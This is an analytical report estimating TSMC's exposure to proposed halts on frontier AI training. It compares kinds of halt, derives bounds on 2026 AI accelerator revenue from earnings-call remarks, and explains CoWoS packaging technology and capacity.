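# How much TSMC revenue a halt to frontier AI training would put at risk

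## What does TSMC sell, and what would a training halt stop?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It makes nearly all the leading AI accelerators, the data-centre chips used to train and run AI models. During 2026, politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies proposed ways to slow or stop the training of frontier models, the most capable AI models. A halt would remove one reason to buy accelerators. How much TSMC would lose depends on how many of its chips are used for frontier training, who else wants the factory capacity, and what the halt forbids.

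### Wafers, nodes and platforms

TSMC makes chips for other companies. It has not designed or sold any under its own name since its founding in 1987, so it does not compete with its customers. According to its annual report for 2025, it had 534 customers and made 12,682 different products. TSMC estimates the foundry market, broadly defined to include packaging and testing, at US$305 billion and its own share at 40%, or about US$122 billion.

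TSMC makes chips on wafers, discs of silicon that measure 300 mm across at its modern plants. Each wafer holds many identical chips, whose circuits are built up layer by layer over several months before the chips are cut apart. The industry therefore measures capacity in wafers per month. TSMC could process more than 17 million wafers in 2025, counting its older, smaller wafers as their 300 mm equivalents. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which would fit 88 chips of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of a large accelerator's processor, or about 700 chips of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone's processor. Real counts are lower because rectangular chips don't fill a round wafer and some chips are faulty.

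A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's node names (N7, N5, N3, N2) come from measurements in nanometres but no longer give the size of any particular part. A smaller number means a newer node, which fits more transistors in the same area and uses less energy per operation. Here, "leading-edge" means the N5, N3 and N2 families, including variants such as N4, a member of the N5 family. TSMC's "advanced" category is wider, covering 7 nm and below, and brought in 74% of wafer revenue in 2025, up from 69% the year before.

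TSMC also divides its revenue into platforms, according to the product a chip goes into. In 2025, high performance computing (HPC) accounted for 58%, smartphones for 29%, and cars and the Internet of Things for 5% each. HPC includes AI accelerators as well as PC processors, graphics cards for gaming, server processors and networking chips. Phone-chip designers buy the same N5, N3 and N2 process families as accelerator designers, so TSMC could in principle sell the capacity from a cancelled accelerator order to another customer.

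### From design to data centre

An AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, its parameters, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers very quickly. An accelerator therefore needs as many multiplying circuits as its area and power supply allow, which is why it is made on a dense, leading-edge node. The circuits sit idle whenever numbers arrive too slowly from memory, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right next to the processor and connect the two with wiring much finer than an ordinary circuit board can carry. TSMC does this with CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), which joins processor and memory side by side in one package. A phone chip also needs a leading-edge node but can do without CoWoS.

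Nvidia's H100 is a convenient accelerator to follow. It dates from 2022 and is no longer a leading product, but researchers still use it as a unit of computing capacity. Nvidia's engineers design the processor and send the finished layout to TSMC, because Nvidia has no chip factory of its own. Some large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, do the same with their own accelerators, often with a design partner such as Broadcom. These chips are called custom accelerators, or ASICs.

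TSMC then prints the H100's processor on wafers, using a version of its N5 process family. Most AI chips came from that family in late 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI. The draft puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors in AI chips at around 90%. Two or three other companies dominate the supply of HBM, the memory. The CoWoS package joins the processor and memory, and after testing, the finished accelerator goes to a server manufacturer, which may fit eight of them into one machine. A hyperscaler or an AI company installs the servers in a data centre and either uses them itself or rents them out.

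TSMC earns money on AI accelerators by making the wafers and packaging the chips. This is only part of the final buyer's price, which also covers the memory and Nvidia's margin. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each. TSMC makes its sale well before the accelerator does any work, so a training halt could not undo revenue from chips already delivered. It would affect TSMC through later orders and any existing orders that customers managed to cancel or postpone.

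### Training and inference

An H100 in a data centre can do both training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters repeatedly until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model for users without changing its parameters. Developers usually train in stages. Pretraining sets the parameters from a very large body of data, and post-training then refines them for particular skills or behaviour.

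The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in about 28 hours.

The same accelerator can be used for training or inference, and TSMC doesn't need to know which the buyer intends. Training spreads one calculation over many accelerators that must constantly exchange results, so it needs much faster connections between them than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025. Scher and colleagues suggest enforcing a halt by restricting accelerators to slow connections, so that they could still be used to answer users' questions but not for a large training run. A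 halt on training would therefore remove one use of TSMC's product and leave the product working. How large that use is depends partly on definitions. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates large amounts of text or code and learns from the results. Much of this computing resembles inference, but the MIRI draft counts the whole process as training.

### Three kinds of halt

For TSMC, the most important feature of any proposal is whether it restricts chips or only their use. A *short wait* is a delay of weeks or months between one frontier model and the next. A *training-only halt* stops frontier training runs but leaves inference and chip sales unrestricted. A *halt with chip limits* also restricts the production or sale of new accelerators. Only a halt with chip limits would legally restrict TSMC's sales. Under the other two, TSMC could still sell every accelerator it could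 make, and it would lose revenue only if customers ordered fewer.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advocates a short wait. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines five principles for US legislation and calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One principle is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026) reproduces the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. During the wait, developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. This restricts the use of a finished model but does not forbid training, so a laboratory could keep all its accelerators running throughout.

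Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). The postponement is the closest thing so far to a literal short wait, but it is mild because research continued in the meantime. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Such delays are also small for a chip buyer, because accelerators typically stay in use for a few years, and one that stood idle for a full 90 days would lose about 8% of a three-year life.

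Amodei's plan includes stronger measures. The government could block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, and a regulator who often used that power would impose something close to a training-only halt. Amodei also supports three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes them as part of the answer to the worry that China would overtake a more cautious United States. Chip controls aimed at China could affect TSMC's sales by law, but they are separate from the waiting period and could take effect without a halt.

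It is harder to find a document that matches the training-only halt. The best-known candidate is the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, had signed by its publication in July or soon after. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask for a halt or mention chips. It is still unclear what pacing would involve. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean moderating when developers reach AI above a specified level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which means choosing a speed, from a pause, and complains that nobody knows how to implement pacing. Governments would get a training-only halt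 if they built the tools the signers want and then used them to set the speed of frontier training to zero.

An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), comes closer to that rule. Its main provision would ban developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computing. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September to ban AI "superintelligence" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). If a ban applied only to training, a hyperscaler could still order accelerators for inference or for training runs too small to be covered. It might also order some to have ready for when the ban ended. How many it ordered would depend on its forecast of demand.

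The MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) is the model for a halt with chip limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These training limits are already severe, because they are well below even the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model cited in the draft, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Governments could change the numbers or allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

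Under the chip provisions, inspectors would track each new accelerator from the fabrication of its processor and memory through packaging, testing and assembly to its installation in a declared data centre. Any plant without acceptable tracking would have to stop making AI chips until tracking was in place, so TSMC could face an interruption at the start even if it cooperated fully. After that, sales of AI chips within and between member countries would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to anyone else a presumption of denial. Members could still trade other advanced chips freely among themselves, which would protect TSMC's phone and PC business. A separate article restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of fabricating them. Phone chips are made on the same nodes as AI chips, so this restriction could also slow the development of nodes for phone chips.

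A further clause, which matters more for revenue, would let an executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, limit the world's annual production of AI chips to what is needed to replace old ones and for "modest expansion" in approved uses. Scher and colleagues give no figure for this limit, but in a fast-growing industry, replacement alone would allow little production. If AI chips last four years and output has doubled every year, the chips now due for replacement would equal a sixteenth of current output, or about 6%. Scher and colleagues also consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring them and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, but they prefer to let production continue because of the benefits the chips could bring.

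Whether the rules bound TSMC directly would depend partly on Taiwan's government. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspection of its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for its chip plants. Even without Taiwan's consent, the rules would cover most of TSMC's market if the United States joined, because customers headquartered in North America accounted for 75% of its revenue in 2025.

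## How much of TSMC's revenue comes from AI chips?

TSMC doesn't report AI chip revenue separately in its quarterly results, but includes it in the broader high-performance computing (HPC) platform. The only evidence on accelerators alone is a few remarks by executives on earnings calls. They last gave a number in January 2026, for 2025, so any figure for 2026 has to be calculated.

### The accelerator share and the growth forecast

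C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in his prepared remarks on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI accelerators accounted for a "high-teens percent" of revenue in 2025. On revenue of US$122 billion, an 18% share would be about US$22 billion, though "high-teens" could mean anything from 17% (US$20.7 billion) to 19% (US$23.2 billion).

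HPC as a whole brought in 58% of revenue, or about US$71 billion. By TSMC's count, accelerators made up less than a third of HPC revenue in 2025, so treating the HPC share as the AI share would overstate accelerator revenue about threefold.

On the same call, Wei raised the long-term forecast for accelerator revenue growth to a compound rate approaching the mid-to-high 50s percent a year from 2024 to 2029. The previous forecast was in the mid-40s, and by October 2025 growth was running slightly above that, according to an automated call summary from VectorShift. TSMC forecast total revenue growth approaching 25% a year over the same period.

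Put together, the two forecasts imply a large change in what TSMC sells. Revenue in 2024 was about US$90 billion, and five years of 25% growth would take it to about US$274 billion in 2029. If accelerator revenue grew 57% a year from US$22 billion in 2025, it would reach about US$133 billion, or roughly half of that total. So on TSMC's January numbers, a halt in 2029 would threaten a much larger share of revenue than a halt in 2026. (TSMC gave neither 2029 figure, and both growth rates now look too low.)

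TSMC has since raised its forecast for total 2026 revenue growth on every call. In January it expected growth of close to 30% in US dollars. It raised that to more than 30% in April (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), slightly more than 40% in July (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and 44% in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The increase from 30% to 44% adds about US$17 billion to forecast 2026 revenue.

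Wei has not updated the accelerator forecast in the same way. In July, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan asked whether TSMC was ready to revise it. Wei answered that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger" but declined to give a number because the number kept increasing. In October he said only that growth "probably will be higher" than the January rate, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

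### What TSMC counts as an AI accelerator

Wei gave the January figure without defining "AI accelerator". In July, Jeff Su, TSMC's director of investor relations, restated Chan's question for Wei and added, "what is our definition of AI accelerator", but Wei's answer dealt only with growth. Remarks on that call and others do clarify part of what the term covers.

Wei said in October that the accelerator figure excludes server CPUs, as EconoTimes reported. These are the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software and manage the accelerators' work. Their exclusion matters more than it did a year ago because of agentic AI, models that carry out tasks in many steps instead of answering a single question. In July Wei said that agents were making CPUs prominent again in AI data centres, and that the resulting demand came "in addition to AI accelerators".

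The accelerator figure very probably excludes networking chips too. In October Wei listed three sources of AI-related demand: accelerators, CPUs for agentic AI, and networking chips (Chinese transcript in 张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The list doesn't define the accelerator figure, but it would be odd to name networking chips separately if the figure already included them. A customer that cancelled a training cluster would also need fewer networking chips.

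TSMC makes some HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of each memory stack. In April Wei listed the users of 3 nm technology as smartphones, cars, the Internet of Things and "HPC/AI, including HBM base dies". This puts base dies on the AI side of TSMC's business, but "HPC/AI" is broader than "AI accelerators", so the high-teens figure may or may not include them.

Wei also did not say whether accelerator revenue includes what TSMC charges to package the chips. He gave it as a share of total revenue, which covers packaging and testing as well as wafers. If accelerator revenue leaves packaging out, the high-teens figure understates the share of TSMC's revenue that comes from accelerators.

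The accelerator figure is too narrow for estimating the revenue a halt would put at risk, and the HPC figure is too broad. AI data centres also need server CPUs and networking chips, many of which TSMC makes. TSMC's HPC revenue excluding accelerators was about US$49 billion in 2025. Every 10% of that revenue that came from chips for AI data centres would add about US$5 billion to the accelerator figure, or 4% of TSMC's total revenue. TSMC has not disclosed the actual share.

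### Growth by platform and node

TSMC reports its platform figures regularly, and they changed a great deal within a year. The shares for the third quarter of 2025 come from BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, and those for the third quarter of 2026 from 张. The dollar amounts are those shares multiplied by revenue of US$33.1 billion and US$46.7 billion, respectively.

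| Platform | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 57% (US$18.9bn) | 68% (US$31.8bn) | +US$12.9bn |
| Smartphones | 30% (US$9.9bn) | 21% (US$9.8bn) | −US$0.1bn |
| Internet of Things | 5% (US$1.7bn) | 4% (US$1.9bn) | +US$0.2bn |
| Cars | 5% (US$1.7bn) | 4% (US$1.9bn) | +US$0.2bn |
| Digital consumer electronics | 1% (US$0.3bn) | 1% (US$0.5bn) | +US$0.1bn |

HPC accounted for about 95% of the growth. Smartphone revenue was flat, and the small fall in the table is well within the rounding error of the percentages. The smartphone share fell from 30% to 21% because TSMC's other revenue grew.

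Most of the increase came in 2026. HPC revenue was about US$18.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or 55% of the total. It rose to US$21.9 billion, US$26.5 billion and US$31.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, an increase of 71% in nine months.

PC processors probably contributed little to the growth. In April Wei said that higher memory prices had somewhat softened the PC and smartphone markets, though expensive phones were still selling well. The growth more likely came from accelerators, server CPUs and networking chips, all of which go into AI data centres in large numbers.

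The node figures are shares of wafer revenue, not total revenue, and TSMC's calls don't give wafer revenue in dollars. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports the same shares for the third quarter of 2026 as the transcript. The last column below is a rough calculation of revenue growth on each node, which assumes that wafer revenue grew at the same 41% as total revenue.

| Node | Share of wafer revenue, Q3 2025 | Share of wafer revenue, Q3 2026 | Approximate growth in dollars |
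|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 0% | 8% | new |
| N3 | 23% | 33% | +100% |
| N5 | 37% | 28% | +7% |
| N7 | 14% | 10% | about 0% |
| Older | 26% | 21% | +14% |

The leading-edge nodes (N5, N3 and N2) rose from 60% to 69% of wafer revenue. On the same assumption, their revenue grew by about 62%, close to HPC's 68%. N3 accounted for more than half of the growth in wafer revenue.

TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node that has reached its planned size, but in April Wei announced new N3 factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. When a Bank of America analyst asked which applications justified them, Wei replied, "It's still the HPC AI applications." TSMC is also converting N5 equipment to N3, which helps explain why N5 revenue hardly grew. Late in 2025 most AI chips still came from the N5 family, so the growth in N3 is consistent with accelerators moving to the newer node.

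N2 is harder to assign. TSMC started making N2 chips in volume only in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Wei attributes the demand to both smartphones and HPC. Because total smartphone revenue was flat, any phone chips now made on N2 must largely have replaced phone chips on older nodes. But the node figures don't distinguish between phone chips, accelerators and server CPUs. Wei said in July that all AI processors use the same kind of leading-edge technology, and that TSMC works with customers to allocate wafers among CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators. Because wafers are scarce, the mix of products depends on these allocations as well as on demand.

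### Bounds for 2026

The first input is total revenue for the year, which is about US$176 billion based on 44% growth from US$122 billion. TSMC's reported revenue for the first three quarters (US$35.9 billion, US$40.2 billion and US$46.7 billion) and the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast (US$53.3 billion) add up to about the same total. According to 张, the market had expected US$50.35 billion for the fourth quarter, which would have put the year at about US$173 billion.

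TSMC's monthly sales reports will show whether it is on course to reach the midpoint of its fourth-quarter revenue guidance. At TSMC's assumed exchange rate, that requires an average of about NT$565 billion a month, 10% above September. Revenue was NT$514.8 billion in August (TSMC, 2026) and NT$511.9 billion in September (黃, 2026). The August report appeared on 10 September, so the November report should appear around 10 December. The monthly reports do not divide revenue by product, so they will not show the share from accelerators.

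A low figure for accelerators comes from the January growth rate. Taking 18% of 2025 revenue as the starting point and 57% as the middle of "mid-to-high fifties":

- Accelerators in 2025: 18% of US$122 billion = US$22.0 billion
- Accelerators in 2026: US$22.0 billion × 1.57 = US$34.5 billion
- Share of 2026 revenue: 34.5 ÷ 176 = just under 20%

A starting share of 17% and growth of 55% would give US$32 billion (18%), while a share of 19% and growth of 58% would give US$37 billion (21%).

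Treating all HPC growth since 2025 as growth in accelerators gives a high estimate. TSMC has not yet reported HPC's share of revenue for the fourth quarter of 2026, so the calculation assumes it stays at 68%.

- HPC in the first three quarters of 2026: 21.9 + 26.5 + 31.8 = US$80.2 billion
- HPC in the fourth quarter: 68% of US$53.3 billion = US$36.2 billion
- HPC in all of 2026: US$116.4 billion, or 66% of revenue
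- Growth since 2025: 116.4 − 70.8 = US$45.6 billion
- Accelerators in 2026: 22.0 + 45.6 = about US$68 billion, or 38% of revenue

A fourth-quarter HPC share of 66% or 70% would move the result by only about US$1 billion.

Neither bound is likely to be close to the truth, because each implies something strange about the rest of HPC, which brought in about US$49 billion in 2025. Under the low figure, revenue from all the other HPC chips would have to grow 68% in 2026, faster than revenue from accelerators. None of the US$17 billion that TSMC has added to its forecast since January would come from accelerators either, even though Wei has said twice that their growth is stronger than the January rate. Under the high figure, the other HPC chips would not grow at all, and this is hard to square with what Wei has said about CPUs and networking. (Accelerator revenue could exceed the high figure only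 if the rest of HPC shrank, for instance because PC sales collapsed.)

The table shows how the estimate depends on growth in the rest of HPC.

| Growth in other HPC revenue, 2026 | AI accelerator revenue | Share of TSMC revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (low figure) | US$34.5bn | 20% |
| 44% (same as TSMC as a whole) | US$46bn | 26% |
| 25% | US$55bn | 31% |
| 0% (high figure) | US$68bn | 38% |

Accelerators seem most likely to account for between a quarter and a third of TSMC's revenue in 2026. In January TSMC expected them to be the largest contributor to its revenue growth through 2029. If they supplied at least half of the growth in HPC in 2026, accelerator revenue would be at least US$45 billion, or about 25% of the total. To reach a third, they would have to supply about 80% of that growth, which is possible but leaves little for the CPUs and networking chips that Wei has repeatedly mentioned.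 This estimate is a judgement about plausible growth rates, and Wei could replace it by giving a figure in January 2027.

Analysts' October forecasts of TSMC's capital spending don't narrow the range for the accelerator share. TSMC plans to spend US$60–64 billion in 2026. For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecast US$85 billion and UBS US$90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey was US$75 billion, according to 张. These analysts clearly expect demand to keep growing, but a factory for leading-edge wafers can make CPUs or phone chips as well as accelerators.

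The share may also be rising quickly within the year, which the annual figures don't show. If the rest of HPC stayed at its 2025 average of US$12.2 billion a quarter, as the high figure assumes, accelerators would have made up 27% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 36% in the second and 42% in the third. The true shares are probably lower, but when a halt began in 2027, TSMC would depend more on accelerators than it did on average in 2026.

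## How does CoWoS packaging work, and how much capacity has TSMC built?

An accelerator needs both leading-edge wafer capacity and CoWoS packaging capacity from TSMC, and both are scarce. After a halt, TSMC would have more trouble finding other customers for the packaging lines than for the wafer capacity, because few other chips need CoWoS. Packaging also seems to be in shorter supply. Wei told analysts on TSMC's July 2026 call that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

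### From blank wafer to finished package

Chip on Wafer on Substrate (CoWoS) is named for its order of assembly. Chips go onto a wafer, and pieces of that wafer go onto a substrate. This wafer is separate from the one that carries the processors, and TSMC turns it into interposers, which are thin layers of wiring that link a processor to its memory.

The H100 uses the original version of CoWoS. To make the interposer, TSMC starts with a plain silicon wafer that will hold no transistors. It etches narrow holes about a tenth of a millimetre deep, lines them with insulator and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry power and signals between the two faces of the interposer. TSMC then prints several layers of copper wiring on top, with lines less than a micrometre wide. These lines are coarse by the standards of modern chips, so TSMC can make interposers on much older equipment,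 without taking up the N5 or N3 tools it uses for processors.

Next, a machine places the finished processors and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, lining up thousands of tiny solder bumps with the wiring. TSMC melts the solder, fills the gaps with resin and moulds a protective layer around the chips. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper vias show, adds a set of larger bumps and cuts the wafer into separate modules.

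Each module goes onto a substrate, a small board of resin and copper that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board. Silicon and resin expand by different amounts when they heat up, so a stiffening ring or lid keeps the package flat, which gets harder as packages grow.

Testing takes place throughout because a fault found later wastes more parts. A bad processor wastes the several good memory stacks packaged with it, and a bad joint wastes every part in the package. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 98% of packages are good, so few expensive parts now go to waste at this stage. Test equipment has also become a bottleneck. Wei said in July that some customers' products needed so much testing that test machines were in short supply and TSMC had to spend more on them.

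### CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L

The process above is CoWoS-S, in which the whole interposer is silicon. It offers the finest wiring, but a large sheet of thin silicon is expensive and cracks easily. TSMC has made these interposers as large as a little over three times the area that a lithography machine can print at once.

CoWoS-R uses an interposer made of layers of polymer and copper instead of silicon. This interposer is cheaper and more flexible, and it better tolerates the strain between chips and substrate. Its wires must be wider, so fewer fit between neighbouring chips.

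CoWoS-L combines the two materials. Most of the interposer is resin and copper, with small silicon bridges inside it wherever two chips need very dense wiring. TSMC can make the package much larger because no single piece of silicon has to span it. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which join two very large processor chips, use this version.

CoWoS-L is now the main version. In June 2025 the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES forecast that CoWoS-L would account for 75% of the CoWoS total by the end of 2026, with Nvidia, AMD and Meta among its users. A month later, TechPowerUp reported that AMD and Broadcom would keep using both CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R for their high-end products. The market research firm TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream choice for AI chips through 2028, according to a September 2026 headline on the trade site I-Connect007.

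The mix of CoWoS variants affects how easily TSMC could use its packaging lines for other products. CoWoS-L has spread because AI packages became too large for a single silicon interposer. A less demanding networking chip or server processor might use CoWoS-R or no interposer.

### Why larger packages need more wafers

A lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, by shining light through a patterned plate called a reticle. The largest rectangle it can print is 26 mm by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. A single processor chip can be no larger than this reticle size, which the industry also uses as a unit for measuring interposers. A five-reticle package has an interposer of about 4,300 square millimetres, with room for several large processor chips and the memory around them.

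TSMC already makes five-reticle packages in volume, and Wei said on the October call that he believed no other company could (Chinese transcript in 张). TSMC is also developing packages of nine and fourteen reticles.

Every version of the interposer is made on round 300 mm wafers, so the industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. Larger interposers leave more of a round wafer unused. The table shows the maximum number of square interposers that would fit on one wafer, ignoring the unusable rim and the gaps for cutting.

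| Package size | Interposer area | Most that fit on a wafer | Wafers for a million packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reticles | 2,574 mm² | 21 | 48,000 |
| 5 reticles | 4,290 mm² | 12 | 83,000 |
| 9 reticles | 7,722 mm² | 6 | 167,000 |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 mm² | 3 | 333,000 |

If a customer orders a million five-reticle packages one year and 1.2 million nine-reticle packages the next, its order grows by 20%, but the number of CoWoS wafers it needs grows by 140%, from 83,000 to 200,000. Part of the increase provides more computing in each package, and the rest is wasted area around the wafer's edge. Because of this waste, a fourteen-reticle package takes up four times as much of a wafer as a five-reticle one, though it has only 2.8 times the area.

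TrendForce has also found that larger chips and packages make each device use more wafer and packaging capacity, according to SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026), which dates the CoWoS shortage to 2023. CoWoS capacity can therefore grow faster than the number of accelerators. If TSMC doubled its capacity while the typical package grew from five reticles to nine, it would produce roughly the same number of packages as before.

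TSMC plans to reduce the waste by replacing the round wafer with a square panel, a method it calls CoPoS (Chip on Panel on Substrate). TrendForce (2026) gives the panel size as 310 mm by 310 mm, with pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. The panel has 36% more area than a wafer and no curved edge, so it would fit six fourteen-reticle packages measuring 102 mm by 118 mm, compared with three on a wafer. Wei said in October that CoPoS was meant to control future costs. Panels need different handling equipment, so some of the CoWoS tools TSMC is buying now may lose part of their value after 2028 even without a halt.

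### Reported capacity, 2024 to 2028

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. In October 2025, an analyst asked about the plan for 2026, and management declined to give a number, according to VectorShift. The available figures come from equipment makers and other suppliers, as reported by the Taiwanese press.

The fullest set of figures comes from DIGITIMES's July report, *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, summarizes that report and gives a figure for each year. The 2028 figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted English summary of an article in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

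| Date | Reported CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2024 | over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 |
| End of 2026 | over 130,000 (first plan: 110,000) |
| 2027, target | about 200,000, probably a low figure |
| End of 2027, optimistic view | 240,000–260,000 |
| 2028, plan | 260,000 |

Both reports put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, but they differ on when it will double. The optimists in the July report expect up to 260,000 by the end of 2027, while the TechNews article puts that level in 2028. Capacity would double in one year on the faster schedule, and could grow about 40% a year for two years on the slower one.

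Even the 2027 target is uncertain. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, calls it "market chatter". It is also unclear whether the 200,000 figure is for the end of the year or an earlier month, and whether any of the figures include work that TSMC sends to partners. The July articles all rely on DIGITIMES, so their agreement adds no independent support.

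Past forecasts have been too low. In June 2025 DIGITIMES expected world capacity of 1.3 million wafers in 2026, 28% of it for similar "CoWoS-like" packaging. That left about 940,000 wafers a year for CoWoS itself, or 78,000 a month. DIGITIMES also expected weaker orders from Nvidia to slow the expansion. If TSMC's capacity instead rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it averaged 100,000 a month, or 1.2 million over the year, and the forecast was more than a fifth too low.

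TSMC could still lower the 2027 figure if a halt came soon. According to the July report, construction crews were working around the clock, but TSMC had not yet settled how to divide its equipment orders among suppliers. Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months from order to delivery. For capacity in the last months of 2027, TSMC could place some orders as late as early 2027, so a halt before then would let it leave part of a new building empty. A wafer factory is much less flexible because, as Wei said in January, it takes two to three years to build.

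### Packaging revenue, spending and prices

Packaging brings in far less revenue than wafers. On TSMC's January 2026 call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said advanced packaging contributed about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025. He forecast a low-teens percentage for 2026.

| Year | Share of revenue | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 8% | US$7 billion |
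| 2025 | slightly over 10% | US$12–13 billion |
| 2026, forecast | low teens (taken as 11–13%) | US$19–23 billion |

The dollar amounts are those shares multiplied by total revenue, using US$176 billion for 2026. Huang gave the 2026 percentage when TSMC expected total growth of only 30%, so the share could now be somewhat different.

None of these figures is for CoWoS alone. The analyst had asked about advanced packaging, and Su broadened the question to the whole "back end", which includes testing. TSMC also packages phone processors and stacks chips directly on top of one another. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, names Apple and Nvidia as the two customers that dominate TSMC's advanced process and packaging resources, and Apple's phone processors do not use CoWoS.

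Still, the total puts a rough ceiling on revenue per CoWoS wafer. If all of TSMC's 2026 packaging revenue came from CoWoS and it processed 1.2 million wafers, each would bring in about US$17,600 (12% of US$176 billion, divided by 1.2 million). At that rate, 10,000 wafers a month of idle capacity would reduce TSMC's revenue by at most about US$2.1 billion a year, or 1.2% of its 2026 total. TSMC would also lose a larger amount of revenue from the processor wafers that would have gone into those packages, unless it could sell that wafer capacity to someone else.

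Packaging also takes a modest part of the capital budget. TSMC plans to spend 10–20% of its US$60–64 billion budget for 2026, or roughly US$6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and "others". When Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked in July for a separate packaging figure, Wei said TSMC could not be specific because it moved money between wafer factories and packaging plants to wherever the bottleneck was. That flexibility would also help TSMC in a halt, at least with money it had not yet committed.

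The shortage may soon raise prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (October 2026) says TSMC is considering an increase of up to 20% for CoWoS. The article cites TrendForce, which in turn cites suppliers and local media, and TSMC has not confirmed the report. At 2026 volumes, the full increase would be worth at most about US$4 billion a year. A halt that ended the shortage would probably put this money at risk early, because customers with an alternative would be less willing to pay more.

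### What else could use the lines?

CoWoS is older than the AI boom. Its first commercial product, in the early 2010s, was a reprogrammable chip from Xilinx that joined several pieces of silicon on one interposer. Fujitsu later used it for the A64FX, a supercomputer processor with HBM beside it. Neither was an AI accelerator, so the lines can do other work, but finding enough of it is difficult.

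Server processors are the most promising candidate. Many already combine several smaller chips in one package, and designers who want faster links between those chips could move to an interposer. Demand for server CPUs is growing because of AI agents, which would keep running if only training halted. But server processors don't have to use CoWoS. AMD has for years sold multi-chip server processors with the chips mounted directly on an ordinary substrate, which costs less. Designers who avoided CoWoS because it was scarce might return if it became plentiful, but a lower price would be needed to attract those who wanted to save money.

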